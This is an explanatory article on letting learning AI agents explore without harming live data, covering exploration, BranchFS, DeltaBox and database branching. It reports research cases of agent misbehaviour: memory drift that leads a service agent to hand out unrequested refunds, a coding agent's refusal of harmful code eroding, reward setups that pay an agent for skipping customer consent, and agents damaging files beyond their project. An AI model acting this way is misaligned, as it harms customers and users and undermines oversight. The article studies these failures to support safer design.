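# Letting AI agents learn by trial without writing to the real data: sandboxes, shadow execution, rollback and the cost to learning

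## Why learning agents need to explore and what their writes can damage

A learning agent is a program that acts, observes the results and changes its later behaviour in response. Examples include game players, robot controllers and, more recently, programs that run on a large language model and use software tools to do office or programming work. All of them learn at least partly by trial, and some of their trials go wrong. A bad move in a video game loses points, but a mistake in a company's files or a shop's order records can delete something people need or send money to the wrong person. Engineers therefore try to have the agent make its mistakes somewhere harmless, though it may not learn the same lessons there as it would from real mistakes.

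### The learning loop

An agent learning to handle refunds for an online shop can read the order database, change records in it, issue payments and send email. When a customer writes that a water bottle arrived cracked, the agent looks up the order, reads the price and delivery date, and then decides whether to ask for a photograph, refund the price, offer an exchange or refuse. Each step is an action, and whatever comes back (a database record, an error message, the customer's reply) is an observation. At some point the agent also receives a reward, which is a number that scores how well things went.

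Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models*, give the formal version. The environment, meaning everything the agent acts on, has a state $s_t$ that the agent never sees whole. When the agent takes action $a_t$, the environment moves to a new state with probability $\mathcal{P}(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ and returns an observation and a reward. The agent has only the history to go on:

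$$h_t = (o_0, a_0, r_0, \ldots, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}, o_t)$$

A policy $\pi$ turns that history into a probability for each possible next action. Learning means finding the policy with the highest expected return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}\right]$$

where $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. For the refund agent the unseen part of the state matters a good deal. No query returns whether the customer is honest, whether her bank will reject the payment, or whether she will shop there again. One run through a task, recorded as its sequence of observations, actions and rewards, is a rollout, and training consumes rollouts in large numbers.

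An agent sees a reward only for the action it took. Suppose full refunds have earned the agent 0.7 on average and it has never offered an exchange. If it always picks the best action it knows, it will stay at 0.7 even if exchanges would earn 0.9, because its history contains nothing about exchanges. It has to try an exchange to find out. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) defines exploration as taking actions that do not look ideal on current information but help the agent learn about its environment. One common method, epsilon-greedy, picks a random action a small fraction of the time. Another, R-max, treats anything untried as excellent until experience shows otherwise. Amodei and colleagues point out that neither method tries to avoid danger. They suspect that cleverer exploration could be worse, since an agent that consistently pursues a bad plan may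 do more harm than one that makes scattered random moves.

The need for variety also shows up in the arithmetic of current training methods. Group Relative Policy Optimization, one of the algorithms that Li and colleagues describe, runs the model several times on the same prompt and scores each run against its group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \delta}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and $\delta$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four rollouts of one refund request earn 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful run then scores about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so training shifts the policy toward what the successful run did. If all four rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the rewards contribute nothing to the update.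 The agent therefore has a learning signal, meaning observations and rewards from which it can tell better actions from worse ones, only when outcomes differ.

Much exploration only involves reading data. Liu, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2025) observe in *Supporting Our AI Overlords* that a language-model agent comes to a database without knowing what is in it, and makes up for this by sending many queries. On a benchmark of database queries, success rose by 14% to 70% as the agents made more requests. In a harder set of tasks that spanned two databases, an agent ran an average of 12.67 queries per attempt, examining tables and columns before it settled on an answer. A hint about where the relevant data lay cut that to 10.38, so information can replace some exploration, though in this test it did not replace most of it. Liu and colleagues expect agents to explore updates in the same way, which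 would involve writing as well as reading. An agent that has to find a new crew for a delayed flight would work through many hypothetical sets of changes, each touching dozens of records, before a person chose one.

### Two things an agent writes to

When the refund agent marks an order as returned, it writes to its environment. When it learns from the episode, it also writes to itself, either because training changes the model's weights or because the agent saves a note or a record of the run in a memory that it consults later. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) expresses this second write as an update rule, $\theta' = f(\theta, \tau, r)$, in which a rollout $\tau$ with feedback $r$ changes the agent's changeable parts $\theta$ (its model, memory, tools and workflow) into $\theta'$. The rule does not depend on whether the rollout touched real data, so a practice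 run that leaves the order database unchanged can still change the agent.

That difference can itself cause damage. In one case that Shao and colleagues describe, a service agent's memory fills up with episodes in which a refund preceded good feedback, and the agent begins to offer refunds to customers who never asked for one. This happens without a corrupt record or an attacker. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a 2026 risk report, studies the same mechanism, in which an agent stores its well-rated runs and later retrieves the ones that resemble its current task.

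Shao and colleagues tested seven leading models of 2025 on 40 cases from sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the model a history of past actions and feedback, followed by a new request. In more than 60% of cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the action that had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. The researchers wrote the histories by hand, so this figure measures how readily a model follows a misleading memory, but gives little indication of how often ordinary work produces one. In a second experiment, a coding agent built its own memory over three rounds of programming tasks, and its refusal rate on requests for harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. That drop is harder to attribute to the design of the test.

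The two kinds of write therefore need different treatment. Restoring the order database from a backup removes a bad refund from the records, but the agent keeps the bad habit. Wiping the agent's memory after every trial would remove the habit, along with everything the trial was meant to teach it.

### The main store and what lies outside it

The main store is the database, file system or service whose contents people rely on and exploration must not change. Write isolation is any arrangement that sends an agent's writes somewhere else. For the refund agent, the main store is the shop's live order database, and the simplest form of write isolation is to give the agent a copy of it.

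*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes a small version of almost exactly this shop. Its retail database has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 7 tools that write to it and 8 that do not. One order is for a one-litre steel water bottle at $54.04. The returns tool takes an order number, a list of items and a payment method, and changes the order's status to "return requested". When the conversation ends, the agent receives a reward of 1 if the database is identical to the expected one and the agent's messages contain the facts the customer needed, and 0 otherwise.

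This signal is objective and easy to compute, but it can miss policy violations. The shop's policy, reprinted in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025), requires the agent to list the details of any change and get an explicit yes from the customer before making it. Yao and colleagues concede that an agent can skip the question, reach the right final state and still collect the full reward. An agent trained on this reward alone would therefore not be penalized for never asking. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that later audits found other problems with the benchmark's tasks and rewards.

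Refunds in τ-bench don't credit anyone's card, because the whole shop consists of data files and short Python functions. In a real shop, a refund sends money to a customer. A payment or an email is an external effect, meaning a result outside the isolated state that restoring that state cannot undo. Gray (1981) drew this distinction in *The Transaction Concept*, which sorts a system's actions into three classes. An unprotected action, such as a write to a temporary file, needs no undoing. A protected action, such as an ordinary database update, can be undone and must be if the larger operation fails. A real action "cannot be undone" once it has happened, and Gray's examples involve cash dispensers and aeroplane wings. The refund agent's working notes are unprotected, its changes to an order are protected, and its payments and emails are real.

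Gray described the compensating transaction as a way to correct actions that cannot be undone. If a firm has underpaid someone, for example, it makes a further payment. A shop that has refunded the wrong customer can charge her again if the card still works and she does not dispute the charge, but it cannot take back the email she has read. Gray also counted commitment, when a database makes a set of changes permanent, among the real actions, because only further transactions can alter the result afterward. Even a simple change to an order record is therefore fully reversible only until it is committed.

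### Why blocking writes is not enough

Write isolation is easy to confuse with other barriers around an agent. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), about its coding agent Claude Code, distinguishes filesystem isolation, which sets which directories the agent can access or modify, from network isolation, which sets which servers it can reach. As InfoQ (2025) reported, the filesystem boundary is meant to protect sensitive system files and the network boundary to stop leaks and malware downloads, and Anthropic holds that each needs the other.

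If the refund agent has a private copy of the order database and an open network connection, it can't damage live orders, but it can still read every customer's address and, if a malicious message steers it, post the list somewhere. Blocking the network prevents the leak, but an agent still connected to the live database could delete everything in it. A private copy also doesn't stop real refunds, because they are often sent as requests to another company's server.

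Reads can have side effects too. MDN's *Safe (HTTP Methods)*, a reference page for web developers, defines a safe request as one that does not alter the server's state, but it allows the server to log the request or update its statistics. In practice, "read-only" means that the caller asks for no change. This hardly matters when one person browses orders, but an agent that could in theory send hundreds or thousands of requests a second might well skew a popularity count or slow the shop down for its customers.

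### Ways to explore with less risk

Before language-model agents existed, Amodei and colleagues named "safe exploration" as one of five practical problems in accident prevention. Their example was an office-cleaning robot that should experiment with mopping strategies but never put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. The usual practice at the time was to hard-code the avoidance of known disasters, such as with a routine that takes over a robot helicopter when it flies too near the ground. They argued that this works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all in advance. Their alternatives included simulated exploration and bounded exploration, in which the agent explores freely inside a region where even its worst action is recoverable. They also thought it would "probably always be necessary" to do some exploring in the real world, because no simulator captures a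 complex situation perfectly. Bounded exploration remains a research topic. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) argues that enlarging the safe region and learning a model of the environment should not be treated as separate tasks.

For an agent that works on data, the options come down to six, and in practice engineers combine them.

| Way of exploring | What happens when the agent tries a refund | What the agent can observe |
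|---|---|---|
| Act on a copy | The order changes in a private version of the database, a branch | How the database responds, but no customer |
| Act in a simulation | A program plays the shop and the customer | Whatever the program produces |
| Record without acting | A live request comes in and the system only logs the agent's choice | The real request, and perhaps what a human clerk did with it |
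| Act for real and undo | The refund goes through and a later step reverses it | Real consequences, up to the reversal |
| Act for real within limits | Refunds below a set sum go through | Real consequences of small refunds |
| Ask a person | A clerk approves or rejects the refund | The clerk's verdict and, after a yes, the real outcome |

Human approval quickly becomes a weaker safeguard when an agent asks for it often. Amodei and colleagues expected that an exploring agent would need to act too often or too fast for people to judge each action. In a 2026 engineering post, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts. That may only mean that most of the requests were fine, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them. The company now puts most of its engineering effort into limiting what the agent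 can do.

Such limits also restrict what an agent can learn. On a copy of the database, the refund agent can find out that the shop accepts exchanges only for delivered orders, or that a payment method missing from the customer's profile produces an error. It can make these mistakes a thousand times without harming anyone. But it cannot find out that customers who get store credit instead of cash tend to dispute the original charge with their bank, because no real customer receives the credit. Some consequences of this kind provably cannot be learned from data in which they never appear. It is an open question how much of what an agent needs to know can be learned only from actions with real effects.

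## Copy-on-write branches of files and running processes

Giving an agent a full copy of the data for every trial is safe but slow. Suppose the shop has a bug in its refund software, and a programming agent has three ideas for fixing it. If the code and its supporting files take up 10 gigabytes, three trials require copying 30 gigabytes, even though each fix changes only a few lines.

Copy-on-write avoids most of that work. A new branch starts empty and shares everything with its parent. The system copies a piece of data only when the agent first changes it, so the branch stores only its delta, the set of changes relative to the parent.

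Operating systems have used copy-on-write for decades, but the existing tools fit agents badly. Wang and Zheng (2026) list their shortcomings in *Fork, Explore, Commit*. OverlayFS, a Linux file system that puts a writable layer over a read-only one, needs administrator rights and has no command for moving changes back into the original. Btrfs and ZFS can branch whole directory trees, but only on disks that already use those formats, and they also can't move changes back. Wang and Zheng built BranchFS to solve these problems.

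### How BranchFS branches a directory

BranchFS runs as an ordinary program on top of an existing directory. When the agent asks for three branches, BranchFS gives each one an empty directory to hold its changes and makes the parent read-only while the branches exist. Nobody can edit the parent's copy of a file while the agent edits a branch's copy, so there are no conflicting versions to merge later.

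Suppose branch A now edits a file called refund.py. BranchFS copies the whole file into A's delta and makes the edit there. A then reads and writes its own copy, while B and C still read the original. A one-byte change to a 1 MB file copies the full megabyte, where Btrfs would copy about 4 KB. Wang and Zheng accept the extra copying because working with whole files lets BranchFS run on any underlying file system, and because agents mostly edit small files.

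To read a file, BranchFS looks in the branch's own delta, then in each ancestor's delta, and finally in the base directory, and returns the first version it finds. When a branch deletes a file, BranchFS leaves a marker called a tombstone in that branch's delta, and any lookup that finds the tombstone reports that the file doesn't exist. Without the tombstone, the lookup would continue to the parent and the deleted file would seem to reappear.

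If B's fix passes the tests, B commits. BranchFS collects the changed files and tombstones from B's delta, applies the deletions to the parent, and then copies in the changed files. Deletions go first because B may have deleted a file and created a new one under the same name, and the reverse order could leave the parent with the wrong result. BranchFS then raises a counter on the parent, which marks A and C as out of date, so their next file operation returns an error. If a branch aborts instead, BranchFS discards its delta, and the parent and the other branches are unaffected. A branch can also have branches of its own, each of which commits only to its immediate parent.

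Letting the first commit win suits an agent that needs one working fix, but it works less well for training. If another branch was about to find a better fix, or a fix for a different bug, that work is lost because BranchFS can't combine two branches. Training also requires scores for failed attempts, and a branch that stops halfway gets no score. The Python library that accompanies BranchFS has a mode that instead runs every candidate to the end and commits the highest-scoring one.

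The published code may also enforce first-commit-wins less strictly than the paper describes. The project's documentation, Multikernel's *BranchFS* (2026), gives an example in which one agent commits and the other agent's branch "still works". Under the commit rules on the same page, a later commit from that second branch would copy its files over the first agent's. Anyone who relies on first-commit-wins for safety should test it on the version they install.

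### What a branch costs

Wang and Zheng measured BranchFS on a machine with a laptop processor and 8 GB of memory. Creating a branch took 292 microseconds for a directory of 100 files, 310 for one of 10,000, and less than 350 at every size they tried, because BranchFS only has to make an empty directory. The time to commit grew with the size of the change, from 317 microseconds for 1 KB to 514 for 100 KB and 2,100 for 1 MB. Aborting the same changes took 315, 365 and 890 microseconds.

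Reading is slower than on a normal file system because each request travels from the operating system's kernel to the BranchFS program and back. Read throughput on a 50 MB file fell from 8,800 MB/s to 1,655 MB/s, or 19% of normal. An option called passthrough, which lets the kernel read unmodified files directly, brought it back to 7,236 MB/s, or 82%. In later slides, Wang and Zheng note that passthrough requires a powerful administrator privilege, so users without it are limited to the slower reads.

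*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a competing file system called YoloFS, reports less favorable results for BranchFS. On a 1 GB file that the branch had already modified, BranchFS read cached data 62% to 93% more slowly than the plain file system and wrote about 85% more slowly. Operations such as renaming and listing files took more than 20 times as long as on the other systems. BranchFS also added over two minutes to a 20-second build of the Linux kernel, and a bug then kept it from going any further.

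These results are compatible with the earlier ones. Zhong and colleagues used Linux 6.8, one version before passthrough became available, and passthrough doesn't help with modified files anyway. Their requests were also much smaller, at 4 KB rather than 64 KB. Wang and Zheng argue that file overhead hardly matters when each call to a language model takes between 100 milliseconds and 10 seconds. Their argument is convincing for creating and committing branches, but much less so for a build that touches thousands of small files, where the extra two minutes would equal a dozen of the slowest model calls.

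Named pipes, sockets and other special files also don't work in a BranchFS delta. More seriously, a symbolic link with an absolute path outside the branch leads to the real file, so an agent that writes through the link could alter the main store.

BranchFS also does not control the programs that a trial starts. A failed attempt can leave a test server running, or one branch's test runner can kill another's. Wang and Zheng proposed a new Linux system call, branch(), that would create a file branch and start a process inside it in a single step. At commit, it would end every process in the losing branches. If the steps are separate, a process can start a child just before the system places the parent in a group, and the child then survives when the system kills the group.

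The system call did not exist when the paper appeared. By the Open Source Summit in May 2026, Wang and Zheng had a prototype, a set of three patches to Linux 6.17, which they tested in a virtual machine. It can create, commit and abort branches and kill the losing branches. The barrier that should keep sibling processes from interfering with each other is unfinished, and the prototype does not yet branch a process's memory.

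### Why restoring the files is not enough

Rollback has to cover memory as well as files, because restoring a file doesn't change a program that has already read it. Suppose the agent keeps a Python session open, edits refund.py and loads it. The trial fails and the system restores the old file. The session keeps running the edited code from memory, so the next test may measure an edit that is no longer on disk, and a learning agent would then be rewarded for the wrong action.

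*DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring only the process is just as bad as restoring only the files, because the process then continues from its saved state with files that have since changed.

Common frameworks for programming agents, such as SWE-agent and OpenHands, only partly avoid the problem. They keep the agent's control program outside the sandbox and reset the code with the version-control tool Git. This discards whatever was running, such as a half-finished debugging session, and to get it back the framework has to start again and repeat every earlier action. When Dong and colleagues timed this approach, returning to an earlier state took 14.2 seconds on average. Repeating old actions took 51% of that time, restarting the agent and reloading its indexes took 45%, and copying files took only 4%.

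### How DeltaBox restores files and memory together

DeltaBox, a sandbox from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Huawei, saves and restores files and running processes together. Its designers first measured how much changes between steps of a tree search, in which a programming agent tries actions from some state, scores the results, and returns to whichever earlier state looks most promising. The average step changed 12.2% of the process's memory and about 0.005% of the file system. Saving everything at each step would therefore copy almost entirely unchanged data, at least for the files.

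**Files.** DeltaBox uses a modified OverlayFS that can rearrange its stack of layers while the agent's worker process runs. The standard version fixes the stack when it starts, and changing it means closing every open file. In these tests, that would have required restarting the worker, which would have taken 0.4 to 17 seconds each time. At a checkpoint, DeltaBox makes the current top layer read-only and puts an empty writable one above it. To go back, it restores the list of layers recorded for that checkpoint, again with an empty writable layer on top. The switch takes 0.19 milliseconds however far back the checkpoint is.

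A program may still have a file open from the old stack. DeltaBox gives each arrangement of layers a version number and compares the numbers when the program next accesses the file. If they differ, DeltaBox looks the file up again in the new stack. A file that existed only in the discarded layer stays available to the program that had it open, but it does not reappear in its directory.

Lookups slow down as layers are added, and Zhong and colleagues also measured this slowdown in ordinary OverlayFS. The searches in the DeltaBox tests never went deeper than 15 levels, so they provide little evidence of how much lookups would slow for an agent that changes files over hundreds of steps without rolling back.

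**Memory.** DeltaBox copies the running process with fork, the Unix operation by which a process duplicates itself. The two processes share their memory until one of them writes to it, so fork is a form of copy-on-write. At each checkpoint the worker forks, and DeltaBox immediately suspends the duplicate and keeps it as a template. The template is "warm", meaning its interpreter is already running and its indexes are loaded. To return to that checkpoint, DeltaBox kills the current worker and forks the template. The new worker continues from the instruction after the checkpoint.

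Without a limit on templates, memory use grew 4.7 times within 28 checkpoints. DeltaBox can therefore discard templates, so it needs another way to restore their checkpoints. While the agent waits for the language model, a Linux tool called CRIU writes the template's state to disk in the background, saving only the memory that has changed since the previous save. If the template is gone, DeltaBox rebuilds the process from disk, loading memory as the process needs it. This takes 9.29 milliseconds, compared with 1.86 milliseconds from a template.

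DeltaBox also falls back on the saved record when the worker has several threads or child processes still running, since fork duplicates only the thread that calls it. Connections to the language model would cause the same problem, so they are held in a separate process that is not checkpointed.

A checkpoint is useful only if its file and memory snapshots come from the same moment. DeltaBox therefore takes one only after the worker has finished an action and is waiting for its next command. No file is half-written at that point, so the fork and the layer switch record the same state. The checkpoint becomes available only at the last step, so the search can't select a fragment left by a crash partway through. During a rollback, the layer switch and the fork can overlap, but the new worker receives no command until both are complete.

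DeltaBox uses the same mechanism when it runs test suites, which leave caches and temporary files behind. It takes a checkpoint before the tests, collects the result, and then restores the checkpoint, so scoring one attempt does not change the starting point of the next.

### Checkpoint and restore times

Dong and colleagues compared DeltaBox with E2B and CubeSandbox, which run agents in microVMs, small virtual machines that each have their own kernel. They also tested the replay method. The tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, and the times below are averages in milliseconds.

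| System | Save a checkpoint | Return to a checkpoint |
|---|---:|---:|
| Replay: copy the files, repeat the commands | 313.2, once per search | 14,221 |
| CubeSandbox | 839.8 | 643.9 |
| E2B | 1,072 | 424.7 |
| DeltaBox, from a template | 10.83, while the model responds | 1.86 |

A search of 30 iterations saved 26.4 checkpoints and returned to one 27.8 times on average. On E2B, state handling for one such search therefore comes to

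$$26.4 \times 1.072\,\text{s} + 27.8 \times 0.4247\,\text{s} \approx 28.3\,\text{s} + 11.8\,\text{s} \approx 40\,\text{s}$$

CubeSandbox also comes to about 40 seconds, and replay to more than six and a half minutes. On DeltaBox the agent waits only for the returns:

$$27.8 \times 0.00186\,\text{s} \approx 0.05\,\text{s}$$

The comparison leaves out the time spent saving checkpoints because this happens while the agent is waiting for the language model. If saving did delay the agent, it would add about 0.29 seconds, which hardly alters the comparison. In full replays of 12 recorded searches, state handling took up 41.5% of the running time on E2B, while DeltaBox made the searches only 1% to 2% longer than the model calls and actions alone. DeltaBox's speed also helps when training starts many trials from one state.

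Measurements by Dong and colleagues suggest that small deltas, which they present as the key to this result, explain only part of it. The versions of E2B and CubeSandbox that they tested also save only what has changed. On E2B, 61% of the time taken to return to an earlier state was spent waiting for the agent to respond after its virtual machine resumed. DeltaBox gains much of its lead by leaving the virtual machine running and replacing one process inside it.

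That choice weakens isolation between trials. Branches in DeltaBox share a kernel and all files outside the task's code repository, and rollback doesn't restore those files. If one trial installs a package elsewhere in the virtual machine, the package survives the rollback and later trials can use it. This wouldn't harm the shop, because the whole machine is disposable. But a learning agent might be rewarded for a success that had nothing to do with its latest action. Running each branch in its own virtual machine prevents this, but takes those 40 seconds.

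### What each kind of sandbox captures

Speed alone is therefore a poor guide, because an engineer also has to know which state is and isn't restored after a failed trial.

| Arrangement | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Git worktree, a second working copy of a repository | Files that Git tracks | Ignored files, files outside the repository, running programs |
| BranchFS | Ordinary files under one directory | Running programs, files elsewhere, special files |
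| Container commit | The container's files, including installed packages | Shell session, services, background jobs, open connections |
| MicroVM snapshot with disk, as in E2B | The whole machine: files, memory and running programs | Everything outside the machine |
| DeltaBox | The task's repository and the agent's processes | Files elsewhere in the machine, its kernel, network connections |

Git is the most familiar of these and captures the least. It skips files the user has set it to ignore, which often include large files and sensitive ones, such as those containing passwords. Zhong and colleagues add that Git keeps its history in an ordinary directory, so an agent that can delete the code can also delete the history needed to recover it.

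A container packages a program with its files but shares the kernel of the machine it runs on. Saving a container normally saves only its files. DAPLab's *statefork give agents a rewind button* (2026) explains that a container commit keeps code edits and installed packages but loses the active shell and any running services. This limit comes from the commit command, since other tools can save a container's running processes. *Planarian* (2026) describes a system that saves the processes with CRIU and the files with ZFS.

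A microVM can capture the most state, but its built-in snapshot may not be enough. Firecracker, which both DeltaBox and E2B run on, saves the machine's memory but leaves the disk to a separate mechanism. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) reports that E2B briefly pauses the sandbox, records the files and memory together, and can then start any number of new sandboxes from that record. DAPLab considers this too heavy for an agent that branches repeatedly within one task, because each snapshot includes a kernel and virtual devices that the agent never touched, and the DeltaBox timings support this view.

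How much these gaps matter depends on where agents do damage. Zhong and colleagues collected public reports of programming agents misusing files, and analysed 207 in which harm had occurred or someone had demonstrated an attack. In 29%, the harm reached system files or the user's own files outside the project, which a branch of the project directory would not have protected. People tend to report dramatic cases, so the true share may well be lower, but the finding is still a good reason to isolate everything the agent can write to, not just the project directory.

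Even a complete snapshot covers only the machine it was taken on. If the refund agent works in a microVM and changes orders in a database on another server, restoring the microVM does not undo those changes. Dong and colleagues leave such writes for the remote service to handle, so the database needs its own branches.

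## Branching a database for an exploring agent

A database branch applies copy-on-write to a whole database. On a branch, the refund agent can mark orders as returned, delete customers or add a column to a table without changing the shop's live database.

Databases have long had other ways to keep tentative changes separate, but they suit an exploring agent badly. A transaction groups changes so that the database applies all of them or none, and it hides them from other users until the transaction commits. An agent could open a transaction on the live database, try a refund and then cancel the transaction. But while the transaction is open, nobody else can update the records it has changed, so a long trial could hold up a real customer. Ang, Durand and colleagues (2026) add in *BranchBench* that long transactions force the database to keep old versions of records that it would otherwise clear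 away. A savepoint marks a place inside a transaction to which the agent can return, but returning erases everything done since. An agent that tries a refund, goes back and tries an exchange therefore can't compare the two side by side.

A read replica is a second server that continuously receives the main database's changes and answers queries. It reduces the load on the main database, but the agent can't write to it. A full copy accepts writes but duplicates every byte. Version 18 of PostgreSQL, a widely used database, can make a copy-on-write clone on certain file systems, but only after disconnecting everyone from the original. *CoAgent* (2026) lists production databases among the live systems that nobody can fork. That is nearly true of an ordinary shop database, but not of newer systems designed for branching.

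### Changing one refund record

A database keeps its records in fixed-size pages, 8 KB each by default in PostgreSQL. In a typical page-copying design, it finds a record by following pointers from a root page through index pages to the page that holds it. Suppose the agent changes the cracked water bottle's order from "delivered" to "return requested" on a branch:

1. When the agent creates the branch, the database stores a new pointer to the parent's root page and copies no data.
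2. To change the order, the database finds the page that holds it, copies that page into the branch's own storage and edits the copy.
3. The index page above still points to the original, so the database copies the index page and redirects its pointer. It then does the same for the root.
4. A query on the branch starts from the new root and finds the edited order, along with all the pages the branch still shares. A query on the live database starts from the old root and finds "delivered".

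With three levels of pages, changing one word copies 24 KB. A second change to the same page copies nothing more.

Dolt, a database modelled on Git, identifies each piece of data by a hash, a short code computed from the contents, so it can find the differences between branches quickly. Neon, a hosted PostgreSQL service, instead keeps a log of every change and marks the point where a branch diverges. It rebuilds pages from the log when a query needs them, which can make the first read slow. Two other services, Xata and TigerData, copy blocks of disk underneath the database. A database could also keep old versions of each row and define a branch by a point in time. Ang and colleagues knew of no database that did this, but *Zeta-Lite* (2026) has since described a small one that runs in a web browser.

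The savings can be large. If 1,000 branches of a 100 GB database each change 0.1% of the data, they add

$$1{,}000 \times 100\,\text{GB} \times 0.001 = 100\,\text{GB}$$

while 1,000 full copies would take 100 TB. This assumes that the changed records sit together. If a page holds 40 orders and the agent changes one order in a thousand at random, the share of pages with at least one changed order is

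$$1 - 0.999^{40} \approx 0.039$$

Each branch then copies about 3.9 GB, and 1,000 branches take up 3.9 TB. That is still about a twenty-fifth of the space that full copies would need, but 39 times the simple estimate.

Customers may also pay for more storage than a branch uses. Databricks' *Branches*, the documentation for a database service built on Neon's technology, gives the example of a 100 GB database with 1 GB changed on a branch. The customer pays for about 1 GB if the branch has an expiry date, but for the branch's full size if it doesn't, so letting an agent create permanent branches removes the saving.

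### How many branches agents create

Liu and colleagues report that agents at Neon created 20 times more branches than humans and performed 50 times more rollbacks. They give no dates or method, so it is unclear whether they compared totals or averages per user. Databricks' *State of AI Agents* (2026) reports that agents created 97% of new Neon branches in October 2025, up from 0.1% two years earlier. If Liu and colleagues compared totals, their figure implies that agents created about 95% of branches, which is consistent with Databricks' figure. But both figures come from Neon's own data, and neither shows how many branches were trials that an agent compared and threw away. According to DAPLab's *Branchable Databases Aren't Ready for Agentic Workloads* (2026), many agents still work like developers, creating one branch per change.

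Tree search would need far more branches. Ang and colleagues cite a result that Monte Carlo Tree Search raised an agent's success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, from 3.4% to 30.6%. In one of their examples, an agent decides which warehouse should ship each pending order. It picks a promising partial plan, creates a branch from it and assigns the next order to a warehouse, which lowers the stock there. It then assigns the remaining orders by a quick rule, queries the total cost and uses the result to choose which plan to extend next. Each plan that the agent might still extend needs its own live branch, because its stock levels differ from the others'.

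*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such a search needs hundreds or thousands of states and a way to return to any of them. The database must create branches quickly, answer queries fast inside each one and compare results across them, without using much storage. Programs connected to the database have to branch with it, just as files and memory have to roll back together. Otherwise, two copies of a session could write to the same database, and one trial's changes would leak into the other.

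### What BranchBench measured

BranchBench tests whether existing databases can support an exploring agent's branching. Each run starts from a synthetic database of warehouses, customers, stock and orders. Parallel workers then repeatedly create a branch, change its data or table layout, run queries to evaluate the result and sometimes delete the branch. Ang and colleagues ran five workflows in March 2026, with a two-hour limit on each, and Neon and Dolt got furthest.

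| Workflow | What happens in each branch | Steps | Neon finished | Dolt finished | Neon's added storage | Dolt's added storage |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software development | Add a column, fill it in, run tests | 100 | 25 | 100 | 4.0 GB | 93.1 MB |
| Failure reproduction | Replay past changes to find the one that caused an error | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 63.6 MB |
| Data cleaning | Try a repair for missing or suspicious values | 200 | 26 | 200 | 4.7 MB | 94.1 MB |
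| Tree search | Extend a plan and score it | 1,000 | 33 | 170 | 4.1 MB | 3.8 MB |
| Simulation | Play out random future orders | 1,000 | 348 | Unknown | Not measured | Not measured |

Neon gives every live branch its own computing resources, and its hosted service allowed only 20 live branches at a time. The tree search deletes about one branch in ten, so a complete run would leave around 900 live. Neon was up to 25 times slower than Dolt at creating branches and up to 1,500 times slower at switching between them. Dolt branched almost instantly, but its reads were 5 to 4,000 times slower than Neon's. In the simulation, Dolt failed to shut down cleanly at the time limit, so it has no final count.

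Creating a branch on Xata or TigerData took orders of magnitude longer than on the other systems. TigerData completed only failure reproduction, and Xata completed nothing, partly because the company cut off the researchers' access during the tests.

Plain PostgreSQL transactions completed both failure reproduction and the simulation, while Neon and Dolt both failed to complete the simulation. In these two workflows, each trial ends as soon as the agent has scored it, so no trial's state has to be kept. Transactions on a test copy may therefore work well for an agent that needs only independent, disposable trials.

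In the software workflow, agents added a column and filled it in for existing customers. This changed most of the table, so Neon's branches shared fewer pages with their parent. Neon used about 160 MB per finished step, while Dolt used less than 1 MB. Ang and colleagues treat Neon's figures as rough because its storage metrics started 15 minutes into a run and then updated hourly, so they could miss deleted branches. Dolt used more space in failure reproduction because it keeps the history of deleted branches.

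The speed comparison has a similar weakness. In *BranchBench*, a workshop paper on the benchmark, Ang, Weldon and colleagues (2026) caution that they used Neon as a hosted service over a network but ran Dolt on their own server. Network delays therefore account for some of Neon's slow branching, but they can't explain Dolt's slow reads.

Dolt's developers attribute much of that slowness to ordinary query performance problems rather than branching. In DoltHub's *BranchBench Performance Update* (2026), they trace one slow query to a planner that ignored the table's index and scanned all 150,000 orders. A fix cut the median time from 1,032 milliseconds to 1.58, compared with 1.50 for PostgreSQL. The simulation's evaluation query improved from 44.5 seconds to 4.0, which is still 18 times PostgreSQL's time. DoltHub ran these tests on its own product and did not rerun the full workflows. But BranchBench's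 smaller tests support its explanation, since adding branches did not slow reads on any single branch.

The trade-off between fast branching and fast reads therefore looks less fundamental than Ang and colleagues suggest. Neon's cap and Dolt's reliance on one server are harder to dismiss. Dolt's total read capacity stopped growing at four active branches, while Neon's grew with each added branch up to the cap. Ang and colleagues also found that no system could combine results across branches, but DoltHub (2026) replies that Dolt can do so in ordinary SQL, a feature the benchmark didn't use.

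### Merging into a store that has moved on

BranchBench has no merge step, and its agents have the database to themselves. An agent in training may not need to merge, because it can discard every branch and keep what it has learned in its weights or memory. Merging matters when the agent has made changes worth keeping, such as a batch of corrected addresses, and the shop has kept taking orders in the meantime.

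Replacing the live database with the branch would erase those orders. *Git4Data* (2026) describes a three-way merge instead. The database finds the last version that the branch and the main store shared, works out what each side has changed since, and keeps both sets of changes where they don't overlap. To compare two versions, it in effect counts each row in one as −1 and each row in the other as +1, then adds the counts for identical rows. Unchanged rows cancel out, so only differences remain, with an edited row appearing in both its old and new forms.

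If the main store and the branch both changed the same row, the user can have Git4Data abandon the merge, keep the main store's version or take the branch's version. Taking the branch's version is risky with an exploring agent, because a value the agent tried hours ago could overwrite a clerk's correction.

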